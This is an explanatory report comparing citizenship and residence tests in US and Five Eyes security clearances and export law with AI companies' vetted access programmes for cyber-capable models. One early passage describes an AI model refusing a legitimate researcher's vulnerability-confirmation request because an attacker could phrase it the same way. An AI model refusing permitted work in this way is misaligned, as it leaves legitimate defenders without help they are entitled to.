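# Citizenship rules in security vetting and access to AI security tools for foreign and stateless researchers

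## What clearances, export controls and AI access programmes each ask about a person

Security vetting is the checking of a person before they receive information, technology or tools that could do harm in the wrong hands. Governments do this mainly through the laws on security clearances and export controls. A security clearance is a government's decision that a named person may see classified information up to a stated level, and governments mostly keep clearances for their own citizens. Export controls limit the goods, software and technical knowledge that a company may pass to foreign countries and foreign people. During 2026, AI companies added vetting for customers who want to use the strongest models for computer security. Those customers live all over the world, so the companies and the governments that watch them have had to work out how much citizenship should matter.

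An independent researcher might, for example, hold Indian citizenship, have permanent residence in the United Kingdom and be spending a month in Germany. She suspects that a widely used program mishandles a certain kind of image file, which would let a stranger run commands on any computer that opens it. She asks an AI model to help her confirm this, and the model refuses because an attacker would phrase the request the same way. If she applies to the company for fuller access, someone there has to use an identity document and a short account of her work to decide whether to trust her.

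### Why the company looks at the person

A vulnerability researcher looks for security flaws in software, either as an employee, for rewards, or independently. She reads code or feeds a program odd inputs until it malfunctions, then works out whether an attacker could exploit the fault. She usually writes a small demonstration, called a "proof of concept", because maintainers get many vague reports and act on the ones they can reproduce. Then she sends it to whoever can fix the flaw.

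US export regulations, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), define both the useful and the dangerous side of this work. "Vulnerability disclosure" means finding a flaw, reporting it, or analysing it with the people responsible for repairs, in order to get it fixed. "Intrusion software" means software built to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract data or change the normal path of a program. A researcher who writes a convincing proof of concept to get a serious flaw fixed is doing vulnerability disclosure, but the code can come close to the definition of intrusion software.

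AI models now do a good part of this work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Google later fixed one of them, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*. Before the fix, a criminal who found the same flaws could have chained them together in an attack.

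OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone preparing a patch or a break-in. The prompt usually omits the facts that would distinguish the two: whose code it is, whether the owner agreed to the test, and what happens to the answer afterwards. A filter that reads only the prompt will therefore obstruct many defenders or help some attackers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had responded by putting less weight on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them.

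In a trusted access programme, an AI company gives vetted users fewer refusals or stronger models for security work. OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is called the Cyber Verification Program. Both accept individuals as well as organisations, but individuals can join only the lowest tier.

### Five tests inside the word "foreign"

There are at least five separate tests of whether the researcher in Germany is "foreign", and a person can pass some and fail others.

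A strict citizenship test depends only on whether a person is a citizen of the state doing the vetting, so a Canadian and an Iranian both fail a US one. American defence contractors check citizenship using documents listed in the industrial security rule in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, such as a birth certificate, a US passport or a naturalisation certificate.

A nationality test distinguishes between foreigners by country, so the result for an Indian may differ from the result for a Briton. Multiple citizenships complicate this. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, notes that US arms-export rules count every country where a foreign person holds or has held citizenship, while the commercial export rules count only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A stateless person, whom no state considers its national under its law, has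 no citizenship to declare.

A person's residence can count instead of their nationality. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013 and remain on the agency's site, describe almost the same case as that of the researcher above. An Indian national with permanent residence in the United Kingdom counts as British for the licensing of controlled technology, even when she visits Germany or comes to the United States, as long as she keeps her UK status.

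Place of use means where the researcher is when she uses the tool. OpenAI tells applicants that Daybreak "isn't available in every region", which could mean the region of the user, the account or the identity document. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reported that Anthropic can ban accounts that try to connect from unsupported locations. A location test can block a citizen of a favoured country on a business trip to an unsupported location and let through a citizen of a disfavoured country who lives in London.

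Checks on foreign ownership concern the employer more than the individual. US security agencies consider an American company to be under foreign ownership, control or influence when a foreign interest has the power to direct its decisions in ways that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. Such a company cannot newly qualify for classified work until it has put safeguards in place, even if all its engineers are US citizens. An early October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed broadly similar reasons for turning an organisation down, including its legal environment, the risk of diversion and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. A later version omits the list.

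| Test | US security clearance | US commercial export controls | Anthropic and OpenAI programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Yes: US citizens, with a narrow exception | US citizenship is one of several exemptions | No stated rule |
| Nationality of any kind | Only within the exception | Yes: the most recent one | No stated rule |
| Place of residence | No substitute for citizenship | Yes: permanent residence counts like citizenship | Unclear; OpenAI's "region" may include it |
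| Place of use | Yes: consultants normally work on the contractor's premises | Partly: sending technology abroad is an export, but so is showing it to a foreign person in the US | Yes: some locations only |
| Owner of the employer | Yes, for the contracting company | Place of incorporation decides whether a firm is foreign | Anthropic has listed related risks |

### One permanent resident under two laws

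In US export law, a "US person" usually means a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", a category that includes refugees and people with asylum in the United States. A "foreign person" is anyone outside those three groups.

For certain sections of its regulations, BIS extends "U.S. person" to anyone in the United States, so a tourist in Chicago can be a US person under one section and a foreign person under another. BIS also uses "foreign national" as a synonym for "foreign person". Contrary to ordinary usage, an Indian citizen with a green card, the US permanent resident's permit, is therefore not a foreign national for these purposes.

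Suppose the researcher moves to Texas on a work visa and joins a security firm with defence contracts. Before the firm shows her controlled source code, it must find out whether sending that code to Britain would need a licence. US law counts showing her the code inside the United States as an export to her own country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), a green card gives her the same status as a citizen for deemed exports, so her employer no longer needs a licence to show her the code and no longer has to file a yearly report on her.

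Her position under clearance law has hardly changed. *Executive Order 12968* (1995, Federal Register) restricts eligibility for classified information to US citizens, with a narrow exception. The most she can get is a Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen see specified classified information but is not a clearance. A Defense Department definition in the eCFR makes the same distinction, using "security clearance" for a "U.S. citizen" and limited authorisation for an "immigrant alien". Her employer may give her source code that it could not send to many countries without a licence, but it needs special permission to show her anything marked Confidential, the lowest level of classification.

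Export law is the more generous of the two here, and the reason lies in what each set of rules is for.

### What each system is protecting

A clearance protects information that a government already holds. The executive order covers "employees", a term that includes contractors, consultants and grant holders. Each must pass an investigation, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which means needing the particular information for a particular government task. Investigators look for loyalty to the United States, honesty, discretion and freedom from conflicting allegiances, and officials must resolve any doubt against the applicant.

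A person can get a clearance only if an agency or contractor needs them for classified work, not as general proof of good character. Agencies must keep the number of eligible people to a minimum, and contractors may not request clearances to build a reserve of cleared staff. Without such a need, the researcher in Germany could not get a clearance even if she had a US passport. An AI company that required clearances from independent applicants would be asking for something they cannot obtain on their own.

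Export controls restrict the transfer of technology. BIS is concerned about diversion, the chance that technology will reach unauthorised users or be put to unauthorised uses. Its policy is to approve a deemed-export licence when it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions. Each application covers one researcher and includes her passport, her visa, details of any military service and a résumé that explains every gap. The review is thorough, but BIS has reason to examine her honesty only if the technology needs a licence for her country.

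A trusted access programme restricts a service that a company sells. OpenAI weighs identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. It judges cyber abuse by malicious intent and by whether the user was authorised to interact with the system. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show government photo identification and describe their security work, and it has no stated citizenship criterion. Anthropic accepts either a driving licence or a passport. In most countries a driving licence does not record citizenship, so the company could not apply a strict citizenship test using these documents.

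These differences matter when someone proposes to apply a citizenship rule from clearances to AI tools. A government cannot take back a secret once it has shown it to someone, and it sees little of what that person does afterwards. So it has to judge allegiance in advance, and citizenship is at least related to allegiance. An AI company sees requests as they arrive. Anthropic makes data retention a default condition of its programme so that it can watch for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

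If a model gives a user a working exploit for software on millions of machines, closing the account the next morning does not take back the exploit, so some vetting in advance is hard to avoid. But the company needs to predict whether an applicant will attack someone else's systems, and the reasoning behind citizenship rules for state secrets does not show that citizenship predicts this.

Clearance rules are also written for filling a post. Under the industrial security rule, a non-citizen can get limited access only when her unusual skills are urgently needed for a contract and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A company selling access to a model is not choosing between candidates for one job. If it turns the researcher away, the flaw in the image-handling code remains, and there may be no American to look for it instead.

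AI companies must still follow export law. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that the outputs of frontier models can sometimes be export-controlled technology, in which case showing them to a foreign person may count as a transfer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's Claude models, a rule that lasted 18 days. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

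A weakness particular to company programmes is that the company both writes the rules and judges the cases. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates access for governments, independent evaluators and defenders, and finds that AI companies set the terms for each group ad hoc. The author asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are refused access. Under the 1995 order, an applicant who fails to meet the standards for a clearance can normally get written reasons, reply to them and appeal to a panel of at least three people. An individual whom OpenAI finds ineligible for Daybreak can contact its support staff, but they cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

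## Why United States clearances require citizenship, and what the exception allows

Section 3.1 of Executive Order 12968, *Access To Classified Information* (1995), requires both US citizenship and a favourable investigation for a clearance. Officials can confirm citizenship from a document, but they judge character by reviewing a person's history. The same section bars discrimination by national origin, so an American born in Tehran faces the same standard as one born in Toledo, Ohio, while a Canadian who has lived in Toledo since childhood is rejected before any investigation.

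Section 2.6 allows an exception only when an agency has "compelling reasons". The non-citizen may not see anything above the level the United States would release to her country of citizenship, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of her life. Only the head of the agency or a designated senior official can waive these limits.

Presidents have amended the order since 1995, but the citizenship rule still applied in mid-2026. The July 2026 version of the industrial security rule, Part 117 of title 32 in the eCFR, required contractors to make "every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may need classified access. A June 2026 Defense Department checklist requires inspectors to check for the same limits on military systems. STIG Viewer, a site for military computer-security standards, republished it as *Foreign National System Access* (2026).

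### Permanent residents could once hold Secret clearances

*Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985) reports that permanent residents could still get a Secret clearance if the Defense Department needed their expertise and could investigate their previous ten years. The department's other foreign employees could get only a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). The report came from the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, which the Defense Secretary set up after four serving or retired members of the Navy were arrested on espionage charges.

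The commission recommended limiting clearances to citizens and moving permanent residents to the LAA. It proposed capping access at the level the person's own country could receive, and requiring ten years of investigative coverage and, for Secret information, a polygraph test. Apart from the polygraph, these terms are close to those of the 1995 order. Before that order, the Department of Defense's personnel security regulation, *DoD 5200.2-R* (1987), had also put permanent residents under the LAA.

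In its brief argument for the change, the commission conceded that it knew of relatively few cases in which the old policies had let hostile agents in, but asserted that the policies "undoubtedly increase that risk". It did not estimate the increase, and it deliberately left any analysis of alternatives out of its report. This judgement by experienced officials may have been right, but it is weak support for excluding a whole class of residents.

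The commission also wanted newly naturalised Americans to wait for a clearance if they came from a country with adverse interests or kept their old citizenship. They would ordinarily have to live in the United States for five years after naturalising. The 1995 order has no such waiting period.

### Getting a Limited Access Authorization

Suppose the security firm in Texas wants to show its Indian employee a Secret report on faults in a weapon's maintenance software. She cannot apply for access herself, so the firm has to apply to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles vetting for defence contractors. Its *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes the procedure.

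Before applying, the firm needs either a disclosure official's written decision that the information may go to India or an export licence approved by the State Department. Her permanent residence in Britain made her British for commercial export licensing, but it doesn't help her here because this check depends on citizenship. The June 2026 checklist refers to the person's "country or countries of citizenship", so for someone with two foreign passports, the information would have to be releasable to both countries. *Gaining a Limited Access Authorization (LAA)*, a guide from the law firm Tully Legal, points out that officials judge the country as well as the applicant.

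The government office responsible for the contract must then support her case. It used to do this in a letter of justification, whose contents an archived 2020 page, DCSA's *Security Assurances for Cleared Individuals and Facilities*, sets out. The letter had to:

- explain the compelling reason for not employing a cleared or clearable US citizen;
- describe the applicant's unusual expertise;
- give the contract number and list the specific material she would see, "as precisely as possible";
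- say where the safes holding that material stood in relation to her;
- confirm that the government had approved the information for release to her country;
- set out a plan for controlling her access and another for reassessing her trustworthiness every year.

Instead of the letter, DCSA now asks for the Department of Defense form *Limited Access Authorization for Aliens and Foreign Nationals* (2021), which covers most of the same points. The senior official in charge of the programme, or an equivalent, must endorse it. The box about US citizens is probably the hardest to fill. Because "clearable" includes any citizen who could pass an investigation, it is not enough for the firm to show that she is better than its cleared staff.

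The form is sent with her passport, any clearance certificate from her own government and a technology control plan. The plan contains the company's written rules on who may access export-controlled technology and how it checks them. Typical measures are badges, escorts and separate work areas. According to DCSA's *FAQs — International Operations*, these measures also make foreign employees "more visible" to their colleagues, who should get a copy of the plan.

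The firm's security officer starts her background questionnaire only after DCSA approves the application. The investigation is Tier 5, the level normally needed for Top Secret clearances, even though an LAA allows access only up to Secret. Because she has lived abroad within the past ten years, she may have to complete separate forms for India and Britain. According to Tully Legal, the process includes interviews about foreign contacts and may include counterintelligence assessments both before and after the investigation.

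If investigators cannot cover the full ten years, the June 2026 checklist requires a polygraph test, provided the host country's law allows one. If neither a full investigation nor a polygraph is possible, a senior Pentagon intelligence official must personally approve the access. The ten-year requirement is therefore somewhat flexible, but a contractor's security office could not count on an exception.

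An LAA covers one programme or project and lapses when the work ends. If the holder reads classified material outside its scope, DCSA treats that as a compromise of classified information, the same term it would use for a leak. The industrial security rule also makes an LAA much narrower than a citizen's clearance at the same level:

| | Citizen with a final Secret clearance | Non-citizen with an LAA |
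|---|---|---|
| Access while the investigation runs | Possible, normally for up to a year | None |
| Communications security information | Yes, if the job needs it | No |
| Nuclear weapons data | Yes, if the job needs it | No |
| NATO information | Yes, if the job needs it | Only for citizens of NATO countries, on one NATO contract, with a certificate from their own government |
| Move to another contractor | The earlier investigation normally carries over | New application |

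LAA holders may not see intelligence information either. These exclusions seriously limit a vulnerability researcher, because communications security includes the protection of encryption equipment, and intelligence presumably includes reports on which flaws foreign hackers are using. A researcher could be the best person available to repair a system and still be unable to learn how someone had broken into it.

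The Defense Department collects the LAA forms partly for statistics, but DCSA's guidance gives no figure for the number of authorisations in force. The industrial rule reserves these authorisations for "rare circumstances".

### Allegiance, investigation and legal reach

Neither the order nor the industrial rule explains why clearances require citizenship. Their conditions suggest three possible reasons: a citizen owes allegiance to the United States, investigators can check the background of someone who has lived there, and American courts can punish a citizen who breaks the rules. Each reason is somewhat persuasive, but none separates citizens from non-citizens very well.

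Allegiance has the clearest basis in the order's text, but it is hard to measure. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's criteria for clearance decisions, state that "there is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." Citizenship therefore serves as a presumption of allegiance, because a citizen has a legal bond with the country, while a foreigner has one with another state that may call on her to honour it.

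That presumption is harder to defend for naturalised citizens. Before naturalisation, a researcher can get an LAA at most; immediately afterwards, she is eligible in principle for Top Secret. Her oath counts for something, but her relatives and savings are still where they were. Dual nationals are a more difficult case because they have legal ties to two states. A French engineer with an LAA can see only information that the United States would release to France, while a French-American engineer with a clearance faces no such limit. A permanent resident who has lived in the country for thirty years and raised American children gets less benefit of the doubt than a naturalised citizen or a dual national.

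The need to investigate a person's past is a stronger reason for requiring citizenship, because it depends on what officials can actually do. The 1995 order makes people consent, as a condition of access, to investigators obtaining their bank records, credit reports and records of foreign travel held by companies in the United States. Investigators can use that consent when, for instance, they have credible grounds to suspect a leak. But it would give them little information about someone who has spent their life in Bangalore and Leeds.

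But the difficulty of investigating someone depends on where they have lived. A permanent resident with ten years in Ohio is easier to check than a citizen by birth who grew up in Dubai. Naturalisation typically requires five years of residence, as the 1985 commission noted, so a new citizen may have spent half of the past decade abroad. Section 2.6 has a ten-year test for non-citizens. If this difficulty were the only reason for the citizenship rule, that test would be enough, and a permanent resident who passed it could hold an ordinary clearance, as she could in 1985. Another government's vetting might also cover years spent abroad, and the LAA form has a box for naming a foreign government that carried out the investigation.

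Legal reach is the reason least evident in the rules. The closest the rules come to addressing it is DCSA's ban on sending foreign-national employees abroad to do classified work, which also covers people who intend to become citizens. The worry is understandable because American criminal law applies to anyone in the country, but once a person leaves, the United States has to ask another government to send her back, and many countries do not extradite their own citizens.

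A dual national can also have another country to flee to, yet she can hold a clearance. American citizenship doesn't prevent flight either. Edward Snowden was a US citizen working for a contractor when he took classified files to Hong Kong in 2013 and went on to Moscow. A permanent resident with a house, a job and a family in Texas would give up a great deal by fleeing. If convicted, she could also lose the right to live in the country, a penalty that a born citizen does not face.

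The best argument for the rule may be administrative. In 1985 more than three million people held Secret clearances from the Defense Department, which was granting over 900,000 more each year. With that many cases, officials have good reason to want a first test that a clerk can settle from a birth certificate. Wrongly excluding someone also does little harm if a suitable citizen can take the post. Neither point is evidence that the excluded person was a risk.

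### How officials weigh a citizen's foreign ties

Once an applicant has shown that she is a citizen, officials weigh the evidence about her instead of applying a fixed rule. The ODNI guidelines, also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4, took effect in June 2017 and cover 13 areas, from money to drug use. Officials must consider the "whole person", including favourable facts. RAND, a research organisation, explains that this means no single issue automatically disqualifies an applicant.

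Guideline B covers foreign influence. An applicant's brother in another country is a concern only if contact with him creates a "heightened risk" of pressure, manipulation or inducement. Officials consider which country he lives in and whether it is known to target Americans to obtain secrets. They apply the same test to large business interests abroad and to anyone who lives with the applicant, whatever their citizenship.

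The applicant can answer the concern by showing that her relatives' positions make it unlikely that she would have to choose between their interests and those of the United States. She can also show that her ties to the United States are so deep and long-standing that officials can expect her to resolve any conflict in its favour. Many permanent residents could make the second argument convincingly if the rules let them.

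Guideline C covers foreign preference, meaning conduct that suggests a person favours another country over the United States. Under the previous guidelines, from 2005, a citizen could lose eligibility for exercising the rights of a foreign citizenship, such as by using a foreign passport. ClearanceJobs (2017), a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, called the revision of this guideline the only major change from eight years of review. A second citizenship no longer disqualifies a person by itself. Officials need objective evidence that the foreign involvement conflicts with US interests or that the person tried to hide it.

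From 8 June 2017, the change let clearance holders throughout the government keep foreign passports and use them within limits, according to another ClearanceJobs article (2017). That policy had previously applied only to decisions about access to particularly sensitive intelligence. The government had thus largely stopped treating its own citizens' foreign nationality as evidence of disloyalty and had begun to consider how they used it.

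Two June 2026 decisions by administrative judges at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears disputed clearance cases, illustrate the method. Neither applicant had a lawyer. Hale (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, ruled on 12 June that the applicant had answered the concerns about foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. Two weeks later, Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00962*, accepted another applicant's answer on foreign preference but not on foreign influence, and denied access. The decisions show that officials can find a foreign tie too risky without making a rule about everyone who has one, though two cases cannot show how often applicants succeed.

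Non-citizens do not have this route to a clearance. Tully Legal reports that officials also apply the foreign influence and foreign preference guidelines to LAA applicants, but they review an applicant's ties only if an agency already wants the applicant for a particular contract. Most non-citizens will never have an official review their individual circumstances.

### Why the LAA would not work for independent researchers

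The LAA accepts non-citizens and its checks are severe, but an AI company or a government could not simply adopt it to vet independent foreign researchers, because such researchers have no government office to sponsor them. Tully Legal says that an agency official often suggests the LAA to the contractor. An official is unlikely to do that for a researcher abroad whom the agency does not know.

She also has no contract. She may examine a browser this month and a router the next, depending on where the faults seem to be, but the LAA procedure calls for a list of the material she will need before she starts. Even a salaried researcher would have to begin again after changing employers, because DCSA requires a new justification when an LAA holder moves to another contracting company.

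Each LAA also requires a disclosure decision or an export licence, a senior official's endorsement, a control plan, a Tier 5 investigation and a new assessment every year. That may be reasonable for a metallurgist who will spend five years on a submarine programme. But for thousands of people who each want to test software for a few weeks, the vetting could easily take longer than the research, and non-citizens cannot have temporary access while they wait. Citizens' cases can be slow too. The applicant whom Harvey turned down in June 2026 had begun the paperwork in May 2024.

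An LAA would also do little to change the researcher's legal position with an AI company. Commercial models are usually not classified, and DCSA warns that an LAA cannot serve as an export authorisation, so the company would still need any export licence the law required.

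## Clearances in other countries and what Five Eyes reciprocity covers

The United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) do not all share its citizenship rule. Australia limits all clearances to citizens unless an employer obtains a waiver. Canada requires citizenship only for the top clearance level, the United Kingdom requires it for particular jobs, and New Zealand's rules vary by agency.

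All four also require a past that officials can verify, which Australia calls a "checkable background". An applicant can meet this rule and fail a citizenship rule, or the reverse. After eight years in Leeds, the Indian researcher is easier for British officials to check than a British citizen who has spent the past twelve years in Dubai.

| | Is citizenship required? | Can anyone waive it? | Years of history |
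|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Not for a clearance as such; some posts are for UK nationals only | No waiver needed for other posts | 3 to 10 years' UK residence, depending on the level; less is not an automatic bar |
| Canada | For Top Secret only | A minister can allow temporary exceptions | 5 for reliability status (the basic check), 10 for Secret and Top Secret |
| Australia | At every level | The sponsoring organisation, in exceptional cases | 10 for Negative Vetting Level 1, which most Navy jobs need |
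| New Zealand | Depends on the agency and level | Agencies consider some residents case by case | 5 for Confidential, 10 for Secret and Top Secret, 15 for most intelligence jobs |

### Four sets of rules

Britain comes closest to vetting people on their background alone. The UK government's *National security vetting* guidance lists the checks for each clearance and sets no citizenship condition for any of them. The Security Check, for regular access to Secret material, covers criminal, credit and MI5 records. Developed Vetting, for frequent access to Top Secret material, adds interviews with the applicant and her referees and a full review of her finances. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) sets the residence periods but lets officials clear someone who falls short of them if they have enough information to decide.

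According to UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*, updated in October 2025, vetting officers may ask about an applicant's nationality and foreign connections, but "relatively few posts are reserved to UK nationals these days". Those posts still make up about a quarter of the Civil Service. The Cabinet Office's *Nationality rules* open the rest to citizens of the Commonwealth and the European Economic Area, so an Indian can apply for many jobs that are generally closed to a Japanese applicant. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ take only British citizens, though MI5 (2022) announced that applicants no longer needed a parent from Britain or certain other countries.

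Canada has recently moved towards the American position. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Security Screening* (2025), only citizens can get a new Top Secret clearance. A Secret clearance requires ten years of verified background and an assessment by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), but not citizenship. Non-citizens who already held Top Secret clearances may keep them until they expire or until January 2030, whichever comes first. The Government of Canada's April leaflet *Modernizing security screening* (2026) confirmed that they must then become citizens. The leaflet links wider use of polygraph tests partly to international security agreements, and partners' expectations may also be a reason for the citizenship rule.

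The Canadian directive is unusually specific about how to check an applicant's time abroad. Someone who has lived abroad for more than six consecutive months can provide a letter from a university or embassy, a summary from a foreign bank, or police records. Canadian officials can also get information from another country's vetting service if the two governments have an arrangement to share it. If a country doesn't issue police certificates, or if requesting one would put the applicant at undue risk, officials look for other evidence. They may still refuse a clearance if CSIS has too little information.

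In Australia, a foreigner is ineligible for a security clearance whatever her history, but her employer can ask for a waiver. *Employment screening*, a page by the Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA), gives examples of when the agency may consider one: the person is necessary to a critical objective, no citizen can do the job, or she is a permanent resident about to become a citizen. The head of the sponsoring organisation or its chief security officer must approve the waiver after a risk assessment, and the organisation must review it every year. The waiver does not carry over to another role.

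This resembles the American Limited Access Authorization, except that a successful applicant gets an actual clearance. She still may not see material marked AUSTEO ("Australian Eyes Only"). These details come from AGSVA's *Sponsoring a Non-Australian Citizen's Security Clearance* (2025). The Australian Government has since reissued the underlying policy in its *PSPF Annual Release* (2026) of 1 July.

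New Zealand can treat residence in other Five Eyes countries much as it treats residence at home. The Ministry for Primary Industries, which deals with farming, fisheries and biosecurity, explains its rules in *What is a national security clearance?* It prefers New Zealand citizens but will consider someone who "is a citizen of, and/or has resided continuously in" any of the five countries for the required period. Read literally, that would let an Indian citizen who has lived in Leeds for ten years and has the right to work in New Zealand apply for a Top Secret clearance. She would still have to satisfy the security service, which often attaches qualifications to its assessment of people with strong ties to another country. Residence outside the five countries is one of the most common reasons vetting cannot be completed.

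The New Zealand Defence Force sets a stricter standard on its *Citizenship and security* page. It requires citizenship for Top Secret clearances and prefers it for Secret. Permanent residents can get Confidential clearances on the same terms as citizens.

New Zealand's intelligence agencies consider whether an applicant is a citizen of another Five Eyes country, not whether she has lived in one. According to the New Zealand Intelligence Community's *How to apply for a job with us*, the ideal applicant has been a New Zealand citizen for ten years. Otherwise she needs a New Zealand residence visa and, usually, ten years' citizenship of one of the other four countries. A Briton who has just arrived on a residence visa can therefore qualify. An Indian who has lived in Wellington since childhood must naturalise first, and may have to wait even then. In an information request titled *Minimum Citizenship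 Requirements for applicants to positions in the NZ Intelligence Community*, a member of the public complained about an earlier version of the rule, comparing an American who had arrived a week earlier with someone originally from Ireland, Germany or Paraguay who had held permanent residency for forty years.

### How one government accepts another's clearance

Each Five Eyes government clears people under its own rules and decides case by case whether to rely on a partner's decision, so there is no common Five Eyes clearance. This arrangement, called reciprocity, consists mostly of paperwork between officials.

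Before a British engineer with a Security Check can work on a classified defence project in Canberra, the two governments must have a general security agreement, which commits each to protect the other's secrets. Britain will consider vetting someone for foreign classified work only under an agreement or understanding of this kind, according to the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021). Australia likewise recognises a defence visitor's clearance only if it has such an agreement with the visitor's country.

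The engineer also needs a confirmed reason to see the material, normally a contract. Britain refuses speculative requests and requests for a higher level than the work needs. It can make an exception during bidding if the foreign government or international body confirms the need in writing.

Officials then match the clearance levels. A British Security Check allows access to international classified material up to Secret, and Developed Vetting allows access up to Top Secret. The Counter Terrorist Check, a lower British clearance, gives no access to international classified material.

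The British authorities have to confirm the engineer's clearance to the Australian ones; it is not enough for him to show his hosts a certificate. Each country has a national security authority responsible for such exchanges; Britain's is the Government Security Group in the Cabinet Office, as the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) explains. Authorities use a standard form to ask whether a person holds a clearance. For non-defence contracts, Britain rejects any copy that the person or the contractor has filled in.

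Australia can then recognise his clearance for up to twelve months. For a longer posting, his sponsor can ask to transfer the clearance to Australia. According to AGSVA's 2025 fact sheet, even someone with a Five Eyes clearance needs a citizenship waiver before the transfer, but AGSVA's employment page suggests that only people without a recognised foreign clearance need one. If the fact sheet is right, a fully vetted Briton needs an "exceptional business case" to hold an Australian clearance.

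With a recognised clearance, he can see documents that Australia has marked for release to Britain, but not those marked AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only). If the project needs an AUSTEO document, only the agency that wrote it can release it to him, by removing the sensitive parts or changing the marking.

NATO uses a similar procedure across its 32 member countries. For a foreign national working for an American contractor, DCSA requires a letter from the NATO contracting authority as well as confirmation from his own government, and his employer must request a visit to each site the letter names. People hold clearances for NATO material alongside their national ones. In Canada, the NATO clearances last as long as their Canadian equivalents, ten years for NATO Secret and five for COSMIC Top Secret, NATO's highest level, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Security clearance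 request process*.

### Who cannot use reciprocity

An independent researcher has no clearance for a foreign government to recognise, because she has no sponsor at home either. AGSVA's *Eligibility and suitability* states that in Australia individuals cannot sponsor themselves. A British passport does not help, since nearly all British citizens are uncleared and the British government knows no more about their trustworthiness than about that of their foreign neighbours.

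A clearance granted to a resident who is not a citizen may not give her access to other countries' secrets. Suppose a British defence firm hires the researcher in Leeds and she passes a Security Check. She can now read the British secrets her job requires. But for work on other governments' classified contracts, Britain generally vets only British nationals. The one exception is that it will consider a foreigner who works for a UK contractor on a NATO contract and has lived in the UK for five consecutive years. If her firm sends her to a project in the United States, the American release test still depends on her Indian citizenship, even though she has a British clearance.

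AI companies have so far dealt with the Five Eyes mainly as a group of governments. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was briefing the partner governments to get them vetted and signed up for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. US government applicants had to go through the same vetting as commercial customers. An Australian or Canadian agency could therefore get access through these talks, but the talks gave no special status to an Australian or Canadian working alone.

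### The Pentagon's experiment with an allied gate

The US military has tried opening security research to Five Eyes countries through its bug bounties, which are contests that pay people for finding flaws. Entrants did not need clearances because the flaws were mostly in public websites. The rules on nationality changed several times between 2016 and 2018. The figures below come from the organisers.

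| Contest | Who could enter | Participants | Valid flaws | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, spring 2016 | People eligible to work in the United States | Over 1,400 registered; about 250 sent a report | 138 | About $75,000 |
| Hack the Air Force, 2017 | People from the Five Eyes countries | 272 | 207 | Over $130,000 |
| Hack the Air Force 2.0, 2017–18 | Citizens and permanent residents of Five Eyes countries, NATO countries and Sweden | 27 | 106 | About $104,000 |
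| Hack the Air Force 3.0, late 2018 | People from 191 countries | About 30 | Over 120 | About $130,000 |

Even the first contest let green card holders enter as well as citizens. The Defense Department relied on a background screening before paying anyone, and people who objected to it could give up the money.

These contests were not a controlled test of nationality rules, because the targets, prizes and selection of participants also changed. The 2017 contest drew a large field, including 33 people from outside the United States, while the two later ones used small groups of selected researchers. The results therefore don't show that 27 people found 106 flaws because Belgians and Swedes could now take part. The figures also count flaws, not misconduct, so they don't show that the wider contests were equally safe. In May 2017 the Air Force limited foreign entrants to those from allied countries,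 but by October 2018 it had judged it acceptable to admit people from nearly the whole world.

Alongside the contests, the Defense Department has run a vulnerability disclosure programme since November 2016. It pays nothing and accepts reports from anyone, whatever their nationality. The department also assures people who follow the rules in good faith that it will not seek legal action against them. By March 2024 the programme had received 50,000 reports. That total is not comparable with the number of valid flaws found in a contest lasting a few weeks, because the programme had been open for more than seven years and many reports in any such programme are duplicates or mistakes. Still, the department evidently found foreigners' reports worth reading. It can judge a report by testing the flaw, and once it has done so, knowing the reporter's nationality adds little to that judgment.

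Giving someone an AI model carries a risk that accepting a report does not. The bounty hunters used their own tools on websites that any attacker could already reach. A model with fewer refusals could give its user new abilities, which she could use against systems whose owners have not agreed to testing. The military's experience is therefore better evidence that foreign researchers are useful than that a company can safely give them all access to such a model.

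### Should an AI company admit the Five Eyes first?

A company or government that found an American-only rule too narrow could open access to all Five Eyes countries. One advantage is that the five governments have exchanged secrets for decades and know how one another's vetting works. They can share intelligence about a suspicious applicant, and an American prosecutor has a fair chance of getting a suspect extradited from London or Sydney. A list of five countries is also easy to administer.

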